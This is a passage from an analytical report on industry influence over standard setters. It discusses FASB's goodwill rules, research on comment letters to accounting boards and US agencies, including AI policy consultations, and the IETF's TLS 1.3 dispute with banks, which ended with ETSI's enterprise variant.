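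FASB returned to the subject in a consultation it opened in 2025. *Goodwill* (2026), its slides for a meeting with the IASB, summarises the views of 31 respondents. Some said the figures do not help anyone make decisions, because impairments are so rare and lenders are indifferent to goodwill. Others said that the current method works as intended and that goodwill does not wear out, so companies should not have to amortise it. In February 2026, CFO Dive reported, Jones told the board that amortisation made more sense to him as accounting, but that he was "skeptical as to whether the board could get that through". He did not say whose opposition he had in mind. Some investors were then asking instead for better disclosure of what acquired goodwill consists of. Ryan (2026), in *Goodwill might not be the problem after all*, reported that board member Joyce Joseph thought this belonged in a broader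 review of merger disclosures.

On 29 July 2026 the board chose a narrow project on how often companies must test goodwill and at what level of the company. Its staff proposed ending the compulsory annual test and testing whole operating segments instead of reporting units, which can be smaller. According to CFO Dive, the vice chair, Hillary Salo, said at the meeting that companies and auditors spend an "exorbitant amount of time" on the annual test. She also worried that a test tied to particular events could be complicated to apply. The changes would save time, but testing larger units would make write-downs easier to avoid if Ramanna is right about how companies avoid them, because each unit would contain more unrecorded gains to set against a loss.

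### A board with no other employer

The board that made these decisions was designed to be independent. Before 1973 the Accounting Principles Board, a committee of the accountants' professional association, wrote the rules. Its members were unpaid and part-time, and most were practising accountants whose firms were paid by the companies that had to follow the rules. Ramanna, drawing on the historian Stephen Zeff, notes that the Accounting Principles Board and the committee before it both suffered politically over pooling, a method of accounting for mergers, and that each was disbanded within two years.

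A study group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a smaller body outside the association, which became FASB. Its full-time members had to leave their firms or companies and cut their financial ties with them, which makes the board independent.

The outside groups could no longer instruct board members, but they could still hope to influence who was appointed. *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB* (Chakravarthy, 2014) describes the traditional process, in which sponsoring organisations, such as the accountants' association, elected the trustees of a foundation, and the trustees chose the board's members.

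### Careers and written concepts

A member's earlier career may still matter after the ties have ended. In *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, Allen and Ramanna (2013) compared the backgrounds of all 39 people who served on FASB between 1973 and 2007 with 149 exposure drafts from those years. They judged the drafts from 908 comment letters by the largest accounting firms, measuring how early in each letter the firm warned of less reliable figures or welcomed more relevant ones. Reliable figures are ones that others can check, and relevant figures help investors judge what a company is worth. Fair values are often relevant but unreliable, as in goodwill impairment.

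When more members came from investment banking or investment management, the board proposed standards that the accounting firms saw as more relevant and less reliable. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of such members was associated with increases of about 74% of the average score for lost reliability and about 73% of the average score for added relevance. Those averages are low because most letters mentioned neither concern. The result held when two research assistants who did not know the study's aim rated the drafts, though their instructions treated the use of fair values as a sign of relevance.

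Former auditors made up about 40% of members. Allen and Ramanna expected them to defend reliability, which protects auditors from lawsuits, but found no clear effect. Boards with more donors to the Democratic Party proposed more reliable and less relevant standards, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for careers in finance.

The influence of board members with a finance background is hard to separate from the effects of the period in which they served. The board had no such members until the mid-1990s, and by 2007 they held two of its seven seats. Over the same years, the financial industry grew and fair value became more popular well beyond the board. Leaving out each member in turn did not change the result, so no single member explains it, but that check can't rule out a common trend. Allen and Ramanna also acknowledge that special interests may have influenced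 who was appointed.

Between 1978 and 1985 the board also published its conceptual framework, a series of statements on the purpose of accounts and the meaning of terms such as "asset" and "revenue", which members were to use in deciding later cases. The main dispute was over how to measure profit. On the asset-and-liability view, profit is the change in the value of what a company owns minus what it owes, which favours current values. On the revenue-and-expense view, profit is each year's sales minus the costs of earning them. The board's outside constituents strongly preferred the second view. One accounting firm's letter cited a survey in which respondents chose it by more than 11 to 1. Observers at the time thought the finished framework mixed both views and leaned only slightly toward the first.

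Chakravarthy argues that a slight lean was enough, because the board then followed its own earlier interpretations, much as courts follow precedent. He compared 762 votes on 152 standards with the positions the members' sponsors had taken in comment letters. Members chosen after the framework was complete voted less like their sponsors than earlier members had, and more like one another. Both shifts were related to standards that favoured the asset-and-liability view. Dissent also became less common and changed direction. In 149 votes on 22 later fair-value standards, all but one dissenter explicitly called for even more fair value.

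Chakravarthy thinks selection explains this better than the habit of working together. Ten people who had signed a sponsor's comment letters later joined the board. Before joining, those chosen after the framework had been friendlier to FASB's proposals than colleagues who were never chosen. But the sample is small, and he could not observe the trustees' deliberations. Political pressure or the growth of finance might have produced the same pattern.

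This result is partly reassuring about capture. A sponsor that wants a looser rule has to argue against written concepts, before members who were apparently not chosen to represent it. But a board whose members agree on the main question is less likely to notice when their shared answer benefits a particular group. Fair values suited the investment banks, and Allen and Ramanna describe all three that lobbied on goodwill as enthusiastic supporters of fair-value rules for mergers.

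### What severed ties remove

Board members who have left their firms no longer have a salary, a share of the profits or a duty to clients there, so they can vote for a rule that costs a former employer money without losing any themselves. This removes the most direct conflict of interest on the old part-time board. Members still bring a way of thinking about accounts learned over a career, and they still have the prospect of another job after their term ends. Allen and Ramanna list a possible revolving door between standard setters and interest groups as a question for future research.

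Independent board members still depend on outsiders for ideas and facts. In 2000 all of FASB's members were independent, and none worked for an investment bank. But when Congress made the plan to amortise goodwill hard to defend, investment banks and large companies were already offering the board an alternative, and the members voted unanimously to propose a version of it.

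## Comment letters: who sends them and what they change

Standard setters get much of their outside input from comment letters, which are written responses to a published draft. Anyone may write one, but it takes time and money, and a rule that matters greatly to a few companies may matter only slightly to thousands of other people. Researchers have used the letters to study who writes and whether the draft changes afterwards.

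### Who finds it worth writing

Most of this research starts from a model that Sutton published in 1984, in which a party lobbies if its gain from a better outcome, multiplied by the chance that its lobbying brings that outcome about, exceeds the cost of lobbying. *The IASB standard-setting process* (Georgiou, 2010) uses the model to study investors.

Suppose a proposed rule would cost one company $20 million. A comment letter takes $50,000 of staff and legal time and has a 5% chance of stopping the rule, so it is worth $1 million to the company on average, and the company writes one. Now suppose that without the rule, 10,000 investors would each lose $2,000. Together they also have $20 million at stake, but at the same 5% chance, a letter is worth only $100 to each of them. That barely covers the time it takes to read the draft, so they stay silent. They could split the cost of a $50,000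 letter for $5 each, but someone would have to organise them, and each investor can hope that the others will pay.

Sutton had other reasons to expect few letters from the users of accounts, such as investors. These users spread their money over many companies, so a single rule affects them less. Better information also has no immediate effect on their cash, which makes its value hard to estimate. Companies are usually richer, and their interests are similar enough that they can easily form a temporary alliance.

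Georgiou cites a study of the letters FASB received on its first 100 standards, in which users of company accounts wrote 239 of 13,369, or less than 2%. At the international board, the IASB, users wrote 30 of 2,245 letters between 2002 and the summer of 2005. Jorissen, Lybaert and colleagues (2012), in *Formal Participation in the IASB's Due Process of Standard Setting*, found that the companies that prepare accounts sent the most letters between 2002 and 2006. The companies that wrote were larger and more profitable than those that didn't. Companies wrote more when a proposal would greatly change their reported figures, and users wrote more when a proposal concerned disclosure.

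Letters undercount participation, however. Georgiou surveyed British investment management firms about their dealings with the IASB from 2001 to mid-2006 and found that they took part more than the letters suggest, many of them through their trade association. Firms that stayed out mainly blamed the cost, and few were relying on the board to protect them anyway. In an earlier British study he cites, one analyst said analysts don't write because they expect little influence, since consensus depends on the companies that prepare accounts. The researchers also saw signs that analysts were meeting the standard setter's representatives informally.

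Jorissen and colleagues found that companies concentrate their comment letters later in the process than other groups do. This is odd, because Sutton's model implies that lobbying works best early, before a board has committed to a draft. Perhaps companies misjudge the timing. They may also raise their early concerns in meetings and telephone calls, in which case the letters record only the last part of their lobbying.

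### What the large auditors asked for

The largest audit firms wrote to FASB about most of its proposals. The companies they audit pay their fees, so the firms might be expected to lobby for the flexible rules that many of those companies prefer. *Auditor Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Allen, Ramanna and Roychowdhury, 2014) tests this using 865 letters that the firms sent about 149 exposure drafts between 1973 and 2006.

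The researchers scored each letter as Allen and Ramanna had, by how early the firm warned that a draft would make accounts less reliable. Auditors want reliable figures partly as protection from lawsuits. But a firm may complain simply because a draft is bad, so the researchers also used the earlier study's ratings, in which two research assistants had judged whether each draft would reduce reliability. The ratings covered 127 of the drafts, so the tests cover 737 letters. The researchers then examined when the auditors' complaints about drafts that would reduce reliability became stronger.

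The complaints became stronger when more people sued the audit firms and when the SEC brought more enforcement cases. They also changed with the law. From 1983, courts in some cases held auditors liable to anyone who could reasonably be expected to rely on a company's accounts, and the firms objected more to unreliable figures. Courts and Congress narrowed that liability in the 1990s, and the firms objected less. Their objections increased again after Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

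Allen and colleagues found no sign that audit firms held back for their clients' sake. Auditors objected just as much when their clients were of a kind that tends to want flexibility, such as large companies with volatile share prices, and when a draft concerned an industry in which the firm specialised. They stressed reliability more when a draft drew many letters, which suggests that clients cared about it. All of these measures are indirect. The researchers did not read the tens of thousands of letters from clients, and they warn that it would be premature to rule out clients' influence. They also measured only what auditors asked for, not whether FASB agreed.

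The exception was drafts that extended the use of fair values, which auditors complained about less than the assistants' ratings would predict. The researchers suggest that the firms wanted to stay on good terms with a board that favoured fair values. An auditing standard that made managers responsible for the estimates probably also reduced complaints. Both findings suggest that legal liability affects the kind of input an industry gives. Auditors who could be sued over bad accounts pressed for figures that others could check, which also served investors, and they pressed less where someone else carried the risk.

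### What moved the international board

The effect of letters is harder to establish, because a draft that attracts hostile letters may be a poor one that the board would have revised anyway. Procházka (2015), in *Lobbying on the IASB Standards*, counted the letters on 46 IASB exposure drafts from projects on the board's agenda between 2006 and 2014. Drafts of major projects drew about 206 letters on average and minor amendments drew 72, as Sutton's model would predict. Drafts that the board later revised or stopped drew 340 letters on average, compared with 107 for drafts that it carried through to a final standard. Procházka concludes that the IASB tends to give in when lobbying is massive.

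His averages imply that the board revised or stopped only eight of the drafts. Two of the eight, on revenue (986 letters) and leases (760), drew almost two-thirds of the group's letters, and the other six averaged about 160. Without those two, the gap is much smaller, and it can't show whether the letters caused the revisions or merely came with controversial subjects.

Shields, Clacher and Zhang (2019), in *Negative Tone in Lobbying the International Accounting Standards Board*, studied 1,695 letters about the accounting rules for financial instruments, such as loans and derivatives. They split the letters into 5,078 answers to 70 questions that the board had asked about its proposals. For each answer, they recorded whether the writer explicitly agreed or disagreed, and measured negative tone using a standard list of negative words. They did not count words that were common in the draft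 itself, such as "risk" and "loss". The board dropped or changed 28 of the 70 proposals.

Answers that stated disagreement were no more likely than others to precede a change, but a negative tone modestly predicted one. The estimated chance that the board would abandon a proposal was just over 40% for an answer of average negativity and just under 45% for an answer one standard deviation more negative. One example of a negative answer that didn't state disagreement came from the Australian Bankers' Association, which welcomed the flexibility of one proposal but warned that banks would treat similar items differently.

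Shields and colleagues explain the result with a psychological theory that people resist persuasion when it threatens their freedom to decide. A flat "no" may provoke that resistance, while a list of problems gives the board reasons it can adopt as its own. A simpler explanation is that proposals with more faults attract more negative words, so a measure of tone would partly reflect how bad the proposal was. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the board made only 70 decisions and everyone who answered the same question shares the same outcome.

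The financial industry wrote about a third of the answers and did worse than others. Its clearly critical answers were about ten percentage points less likely than those from other groups to precede an abandoned proposal, mostly because of results after the 2008 crisis. Regulators did better than other groups. The letters alone make banks look weak because they leave out a major concession, the relief that the IASB gave banks in October 2008 without any consultation.

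Letters also seem to have affected principles less than details. Shields and colleagues cite a survey of finance executives in which more than 92% expected the IASB to move to full fair value accounting and more than 76% thought it should not. When the IASB wrote its own standard on share-based pay, it received 539 letters and changed only one of the three points that most writers opposed.

### Comments on US government rules

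American federal agencies have a stronger duty to consider comments than accounting boards do, because a court can review whether they considered the comments on a proposed rule. Early studies found little evidence that this procedure gave business an unfair advantage. However, *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and concluded that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. The influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose.

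The clearest recent evidence of harm concerns corporate governance, the rules on how shareholders can control managers. *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises a 2025 study by Du, Huang and colleagues of more than 6,000 letters on 25 rules that the SEC proposed and completed between 2007 and 2023. When the SEC changes a proposal, it cites the relevant letters in footnotes, so the researchers could check whether each change went in the direction requested in a cited letter.

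More than 95% of letters from public companies sided with managers, asking for less oversight or more discretion, compared with 28% of letters from academics, 23% from institutional investors and 8% from individuals. Letters from public companies drew 70% more citations than letters from academics. They were also followed by about 0.34 more net changes per letter in the direction they requested, and this difference was larger for rules with greater consequences for governance.

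Unlike most research on capture, the study also includes a judgement from investors, the people the rules were meant to protect. Over the three days around the release of a final rule, share prices fell by about 0.7%, relative to the market, at companies whose pro-management letters the SEC had cited in connection with pro-management changes. Prices rose by about 0.7% at companies whose letters it had not cited. Investors in the cited companies apparently thought their managers had gained at their expense. The two groups of companies could differ in other ways, and companies that write letters already tend to have weaker governance, so the lobbying may not explain the whole gap.

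Citations alone are a poor measure of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love (2026), who tracked the binding text of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in that text. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies building a record to defend the rule in court while keeping control of the policy. This weakens the 70% figure in the governance study more than it weakens the finding on changes, because the second measure required the text to change.

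Agencies' responses also vary with what a comment asks for. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter wanted only clearer language, and significantly less often when the comment concerned substance. Comments about a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change in policy.

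Two research groups have recently used language models to compare comments with rules clause by clause. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted comments on US rules, sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a comment with a provision that the agency had altered or added. The final text adopted the comment's wording in 13.8% of the pairs and met its concern in other words in 15.8%. The agency went against the comment in 35.4%, and in the rest the comment and provision shared only a topic. Agencies adopted the comment's wording in 26% of pairs with new provisions and 10.8% of pairs with amended ones. Because the sample included only provisions that had been altered or added, these figures do not show how often a comment produces a change.

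In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments to individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emission limit, in a sample of 36 Environmental Protection Agency rules, and included the obligations that stayed the same. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Differences between rules could explain most of this gap, because among obligations in the same rule the effect was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Obligations that someone had opposed changed about as often as those that someone had supported.

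They also found that most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Agencies evidently change their drafts for many reasons of their own. A researcher who sees a clause move toward a company's request should therefore first ask how often clauses change without a request.

Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency reads any comments, because some people have more skill and time than others to find the obligation that matters in a 200-page proposal and argue about it. Their evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings. The government's bulk data don't show the names of commenters' organisations, so they had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it.

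The number of comments and the rank of the commenter seem to matter less than one might expect. Tran and colleagues cite research in which mass campaigns of near-identical comments had little measurable effect on final rules, and a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued data and technical recommendations. Kinnard (2026) studied comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC between 2010 and 2022, and found that the SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but responded more to higher-quality comments. The stock option dispute is consistent with this, because Congress moved FASB by threatening to legislate, and a committee chair who can threaten an agency's powers or budget has little need to persuade it by letter.

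### Comments on AI policy

If regulators value data, AI companies should have an advantage when they comment. Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea using comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. They kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments after removing duplicates and those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. A language model extracted every source that each comment cited, and the researchers compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

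| Type of commenter | Estimated citations in a comment of typical length | Ratio to business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Business | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| University | 9.6 | 2.40 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited laws about three times as often as individual companies did and government documents about twice as often, but they cited research no more often. Tran and colleagues see a possible division of labour, in which companies speak from experience and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use.

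Researchers had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as the food industry had done in public health consultations. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 organisations produced 55% of self-citations. Thirteen of them were civil society groups, the largest category, and ten were businesses. Of businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure rests on only 117 citations.

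These results count against one version of the information capture that Wagner describes. Companies did not submit more documented evidence to AI consultations than their opponents could match. Nonprofit groups and universities cited more sources per page than companies did, and an official checking a company's claim would often have found contrary material in the same file.

These findings leave open two other versions of the concern. The first is Wagner's, which is about the total burden on an agency. A comparison of comments at equal length doesn't show whether companies write longer ones, and businesses were also the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments, not counting those from the associations that represent them. The second is about knowledge that only a company has, which usually has no public source to cite. A comment with few citations may therefore contain little evidence,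 or it may contain facts that the agency can't get elsewhere and can't check. Counting citations doesn't distinguish these cases, although an agency's dependence on a company for such facts is what makes capture possible.

The researchers also could not test whether the comments had any effect, because many of the proposals and requests have not led to a regulation. They point out that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress, none of which appears in their data. A company may write a short and thinly sourced comment because it has nothing better to offer, or because its staff had already explained the matter to officials. Procházka makes the same point about accounting, where outsiders cannot observe every meeting between lobbyists and standard setters, and the company behind a politician's intervention usually remains unknown.

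### What publishing the letters achieves

Almost all the evidence in this section depends on agencies publishing comments. Du and colleagues could connect a company's request to a change in a rule only because the SEC publishes both the letters and its reasons. Because agencies publish the text before and after comments, Love could show that many citations are a formality. Gaps in the record limit research. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom-of-information requests for 146 comments that agencies had not made public, and Fan and Yao could not tell reliably which comments came from companies.

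Publication also lets opponents answer a company's arguments, but only if they can afford to. It does not reduce the cost of taking part, which was the main reason the British investment firms stayed away.

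## The IETF: commercial participants in an open internet standards body

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards the internet runs on, including the rules computers use to address and send data to each other. Anyone can join a working group by subscribing to its mailing list, and anyone can read the drafts and the arguments about them. Participants speak for themselves and do not formally represent their employers. But many of those employers sell products that depend on the standards, and their engineers write and revise the drafts, so industry co-authors IETF standards on a large scale.

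Unlike the committees for boiler and electrical codes, the IETF has no balance rule limiting the share of seats that one type of interest may hold. It relies instead on the way it makes decisions.

### How rough consensus works

A working group forms around a technical problem, with the approval of a steering group of about twenty experienced participants. Anyone may then post a draft. The working group argues over it on the mailing list and at three meetings a year, and the draft lapses if its authors do not revise it within six months. When the working group's chair finds "rough consensus", they ask the group for last comments. The steering group then reviews the draft, asks the whole IETF for comments, and publishes it as a numbered document called a Request for Comments.

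Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explained that the chair should check whether the group has answered each technical objection, rather than count supporters. If five people warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody replies, a hundred messages of support do not amount to consensus. If an engineer's preferred algorithm loses after a proper discussion and he gets a hundred colleagues from his company to write in, the chair may still go ahead with only five people in favour, unless the colleagues can explain what is wrong with the group's choice. Chairs often ask a room to hum for or against a proposal, because a show of hands looks too much like a vote.

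This rule makes it hard for a company to win by sending more people, but it gives less protection against participants who can keep arguing longer than others. Resnick, who worked for the chip maker Qualcomm, warned that a minority sometimes gives up because it has no energy left to argue, and that chairs mistake this for agreement. Wagner described the same danger at US agencies. Resnick was also writing because practice had slipped. He complained that some chairs treated the loudest hum as the result, and that participants traded objections, each letting the other's flawed proposal through.

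### What commercial stakes did to the pace of work

The IETF's first participants, in 1986, were mostly academic and government researchers. Companies supplied about half of participants in 1993 and over 80% by 2001, as the internet became commercial. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010), published in the American Economic Review in 2012, measured how this shift affected the IETF's work.

He started from a bargaining model in which each member of a committee sponsors one proposal and only one can become the standard. In every round, members incur a cost to take part and may improve their proposals. The member with the best proposal then makes an offer, which can include concessions such as a technical compromise or cheap patent licences. If everyone accepts, the committee is finished; otherwise it goes another round. Everybody gains from a better standard, but the winner also gets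 a private benefit, for instance because its products already work that way.

Some delay is useful in this model because proposals improve over time. Delay becomes excessive when the sponsor's private benefit is large and concessions are worth less to the receiver than to the giver. Suppose two companies each expect to gain 100 if they wait another round, and the current proposal is worth 90 to both plus an extra 25 to its sponsor. If concessions keep their full value, the sponsor gives up 10 and both agree, with 105 for the sponsor and 100 for the other company. If the receiver gets only half the value of any concession, the sponsor has to give up 20, which leaves it with 95. It then prefers to wait, even though the proposal is worth 205 to the two companies together and waiting is worth only 200.

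Simcoe tested whether commercial participation slowed standard-setting at the IETF, using drafts that working groups considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial participation as the share of organisations on a group's mailing list, over the year before a draft first appeared, whose addresses ended in .com or .net. He called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Groups with a higher ratio may also work on harder problems, so a correlation between the ratio and delay would not show that commercial participation caused the delay. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental documents, which go through the same procedure, often in the same working group, but which nobody has to follow. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents, so the time they take is a baseline for routine work. He tested whether the gap in time between standards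 and non-binding documents widened as the commercial share rose.

It did. In his main comparison, of 773 standards and 393 non-binding documents, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Groups became about 30 points more commercial over the period, so the typical standard took nearly eight months longer. Other versions of the test gave a range of figures:

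| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Delay for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | about 8 months |
| Only standards and non-binding documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | about 7 months |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | about 5 months |
| Corrected for drafts that changed track | 12.3 | about 12 months |
| Standards alone | 4.2 | about 4 months |

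The fourth row addresses the possibility that authors moved contested standards onto the non-binding track. Simcoe predicted each draft's intended track by counting words in its first version, such as "MUST", that the IETF reserves for requirements, but this estimate is imprecise. The last row matters more for the headline figure. Non-binding documents came out somewhat faster as groups became more commercial, which accounts for over two-fifths of the 7.8 days. If the commercial groups were better at routine work, the whole gap is the right measure of conflict. If something else sped up the non-binding documents, four months is the safer estimate.

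The delays were largest for applications such as messaging, where companies were launching products and could be expected to fight, and smallest for the basic protocols for routing data, which were already settled. The patents held by companies with drafts before the group, a cruder measure of the stakes, had no reliable effect on the gap. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than the non-binding comparison would predict. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to bargain with because they cannot offer a patent licence or a favour in another committee. The effect shrank to about three months and became statistically uncertain when he compared documents within the same group.

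### Delay as protection and as a tactic

Simcoe does not claim that the delay harmed the public, and some of it may have produced better standards. The group must answer objections, which takes time whoever raises them, and a committee that could outvote critics would finish sooner. Part of the eight-month delay therefore comes from a rule that prevents the largest company from simply outvoting the others.

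The same rule serves a company that would rather have no standard, because it can hold up a text just by continuing to raise objections that deserve an answer. In Simcoe's model, nobody earns anything until the committee agrees, so delay hurts everyone. But a company that already sells its own system may earn more while the argument lasts. When the IETF took up instant messaging, Microsoft and AOL were already fighting over the standard, and both sent in proposals. Delay would have hurt the owner of a large existing network less than it hurt a newcomer who needed to connect to it.

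Simcoe can't separate obstruction from honest disagreement with his data, and his main comparison leaves out drafts that expired. Of the 2,601 drafts that went through at least one revision, 933 expired, and participants told him that these were often failed standards. When he included them in a separate model, he still found that commercial participation slowed standards relative to non-binding documents.

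He suggests that the conflict between speed and openness may explain why companies increasingly set up consortia, which are smaller groups with restricted control, such as the one behind Bluetooth.

### Influence built outside the formal body

Consortia also help companies inside the open body. Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, studied the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), the standards body for mobile telephone networks, where small committees of company engineers develop specifications. She followed the companies over several years and found that those taking part in outside technical consortia contributed significantly more to new specifications. She also found that once a company had become central to the committees, it could further influence specifications already in progress by requesting changes to them.

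Engineers who have already worked out a design together elsewhere presumably arrive with an agreed text and allies who understand it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees stressed this kind of early influence in AI policy. *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia* (Delcamp and Leiponen, 2012), a later study of 32 consortia between 2000 and 2005, found that companies connected through these consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents that the third-generation mobile standard required. So the ties seem to affect what companies invent as well as what they say in meetings.

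Neither result proves that membership causes influence, because a company that plans to invest heavily in a technology has reason both to join consortia and to write more specifications. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that companies contribute not only to steer the text but also to improve their position in the network of cooperating companies. Either way, capture is hard to judge, because even if a formal body publishes every draft and objection, as the IETF does, the decisive agreement may have been reached in a consortium whose records it does not hold.

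### The banks and TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In the 2010s an IETF working group wrote a new version, TLS 1.3, partly in response to Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance. In 2014 the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack that its protocols should resist.

The dispute was about how a browser and a server agree on a secret key. Older versions of TLS offered RSA key exchange, in which the browser generates a secret and encrypts it with the server's public key. Only the server's private key can decrypt it, and a server uses the same private key for a long time, so someone who records the traffic today and steals that key next year can read all of it. TLS 1.3 allows only ephemeral Diffie-Hellman methods, in which both sides contribute a temporary value, compute the secret from the two and then discard the values. A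 stolen private key can't be used to decrypt past conversations, a property called forward secrecy.

RSA key exchange lets anyone who has a server's private key decrypt recorded traffic to that server, and banks relied on this weakness to monitor their own networks. They gave their monitoring devices copies of their servers' private keys so that the devices could read a copy of the traffic. On 22 September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a trade body for about 100 large US financial companies, wrote to the IETF's TLS working group that removing RSA key exchange from TLS 1.3 would stop these devices from reading the traffic. He asked the group to delay its last call until it had adopted a workable solution.

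Kennedy (2016) made a serious case. The companies used the devices to find malware and stolen data, monitor fraud and trace faults through many layers of equipment. US law also requires them to keep readable records of what certain staff, such as brokers, write to clients, and Kennedy pointed out that firing an employee who evades the system does not excuse the company for the missing record. He also objected to the alternatives. Software on every machine is hard to maintain, and a broker under supervision can tamper with it. Saving every temporary key does not scale on a busy server. A proxy that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic at each monitoring point adds delay and new points of failure. The companies owned the servers, the network and much of the data they wanted to inspect.

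Others agreed. Ackermann (2016), in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, who stressed that he did not work in banking, feared the same "unmanageable future".

The cryptographer Kenny Paterson replied "no", because "We're trying to build a more secure internet" (quoted in TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*). He added that the request came late. When someone suggested involving the companies' network staff, Salz (2016), in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, answered that nothing had stopped them from joining, which only required signing up to a mailing list. That is true, but it does little to answer a bank that did not know it needed to follow years of cryptographic discussion. Kennedy wrote that he had only recently learned of the change.

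The group returned to the subject more than once. In July 2017 it discussed a draft that would have let data-centre servers reuse a fixed key. Housley (2017), a former IETF chair who was advising the financial companies, reported that the room split evenly in a hum on whether to work on the problem. He thought more people might accept a version that both ends of a connection had to choose openly. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) proposed one. Stephen Farrell, an Irish computer scientist, objected to giving it any meeting time. The reply in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* (2018) was that the group had never reached consensus to stop discussing the topic either, so the draft got meeting time.

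According to the minutes of that meeting, held in London on 19 March (IETF, 2018), supporters said the new draft met the earlier privacy objections. Critics replied that a browser user who opted in would not know which parties, or how many, received the key. Ted Hardie, who chaired the IETF's architecture board, warned that governments might require operators to hand keys over. Others asked why companies that controlled both ends of a connection needed a public standard, since they could agree on something privately. Kathleen Moriarty, a security director at the IETF, suggested limiting the option to traffic between servers inside a data centre. The proposers turned this down because some companies' servers connect to devices outside the data centre, such as a shop's payment terminal, which weakened their best argument, that the keys would never leave their own premises.

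The hum found no consensus to adopt the draft. *Better Cyber Security Problematic, Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018) reports that BITS then accused the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had backed the companies, arguing that good encryption could have "a downside for cyber security". The centre is part of GCHQ, the British surveillance agency, so its support is unlikely to have reassured engineers who were redesigning the protocol to resist surveillance.

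### ETSI and forum shopping

Ermert wrote that, after the decision, Housley noted the financial industry could go to another standards body, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). That October ETSI published a variant called Enterprise TLS, or eTLS. The server uses the same Diffie-Hellman key for many connections and passes copies of it to monitoring devices. An ordinary TLS 1.3 browser can connect to such a server unchanged. ETSI (2018) announced eTLS as "created by industry, for industry" and argued that without it companies would have to fall back on older, less secure protocols.

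Forum shopping means taking a proposal to whichever body is most likely to approve it. Simcoe cites a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a company picks the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. The need to persuade users usually limits forum shopping, since approval from a very friendly body persuades few of them. In this case there were few users to persuade, because the companies that wanted the variant ran the servers themselves and their customers' browsers would work with it regardless. The IETF's steering group approves new working groups partly to prevent forum shopping within the IETF, but it has no power over ETSI.

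The IETF (2018) sent ETSI a formal complaint in December, signed by its security directors, Benjamin Kaduk and Eric Rescorla. They wrote that the fixed key was enough to violate the assumptions behind TLS 1.3, and that ETSI had indicated in 2017 that it would not use the name TLS for its own work. ETSI changed the name but kept the fixed key. The document history in GlobalSpec's *TS 103 523-3* lists the March 2019 version as "Enterprise Transport Security". In June 2026 ETSI's *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)* (2026) extended the approach to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Servers using it must state in their certificates who can decrypt a session, but an optional annex omits this notice where the client has learned of the inspection in some other way.

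Farrell (2018), in *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, said that ETSI had picked up proposals the IETF rejected as insecure, and called ETSI a body "so easily open to capture". He had opposed the companies throughout. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the industry's intent and action are plain, but the public interest is disputed, because catching fraud is also in the public interest. ETSI described its standards in the announcement as "driven by industry need", so it was acting in line with its stated purpose.

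The refusal still kept forward secrecy in the standard that everyone uses by default, and companies that want the weaker version have to adopt it deliberately under another name. A company is less able to choose a favourable standards body where a law or public authority names one, as the European Commission does for the AI Act's harmonised standards, so it has more reason to fight inside the chosen committee.

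### Where the companies' experience improved TLS

The IETF's unofficial motto is "rough consensus and running code". The same working group readily took other advice from companies. Sullivan's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* explained that Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, had enabled TLS 1.3 on its servers, but more than a year later the main browsers still had not followed. Equipment between browsers and servers, such as corporate firewalls, did not recognise the new opening messages and broke the connection.

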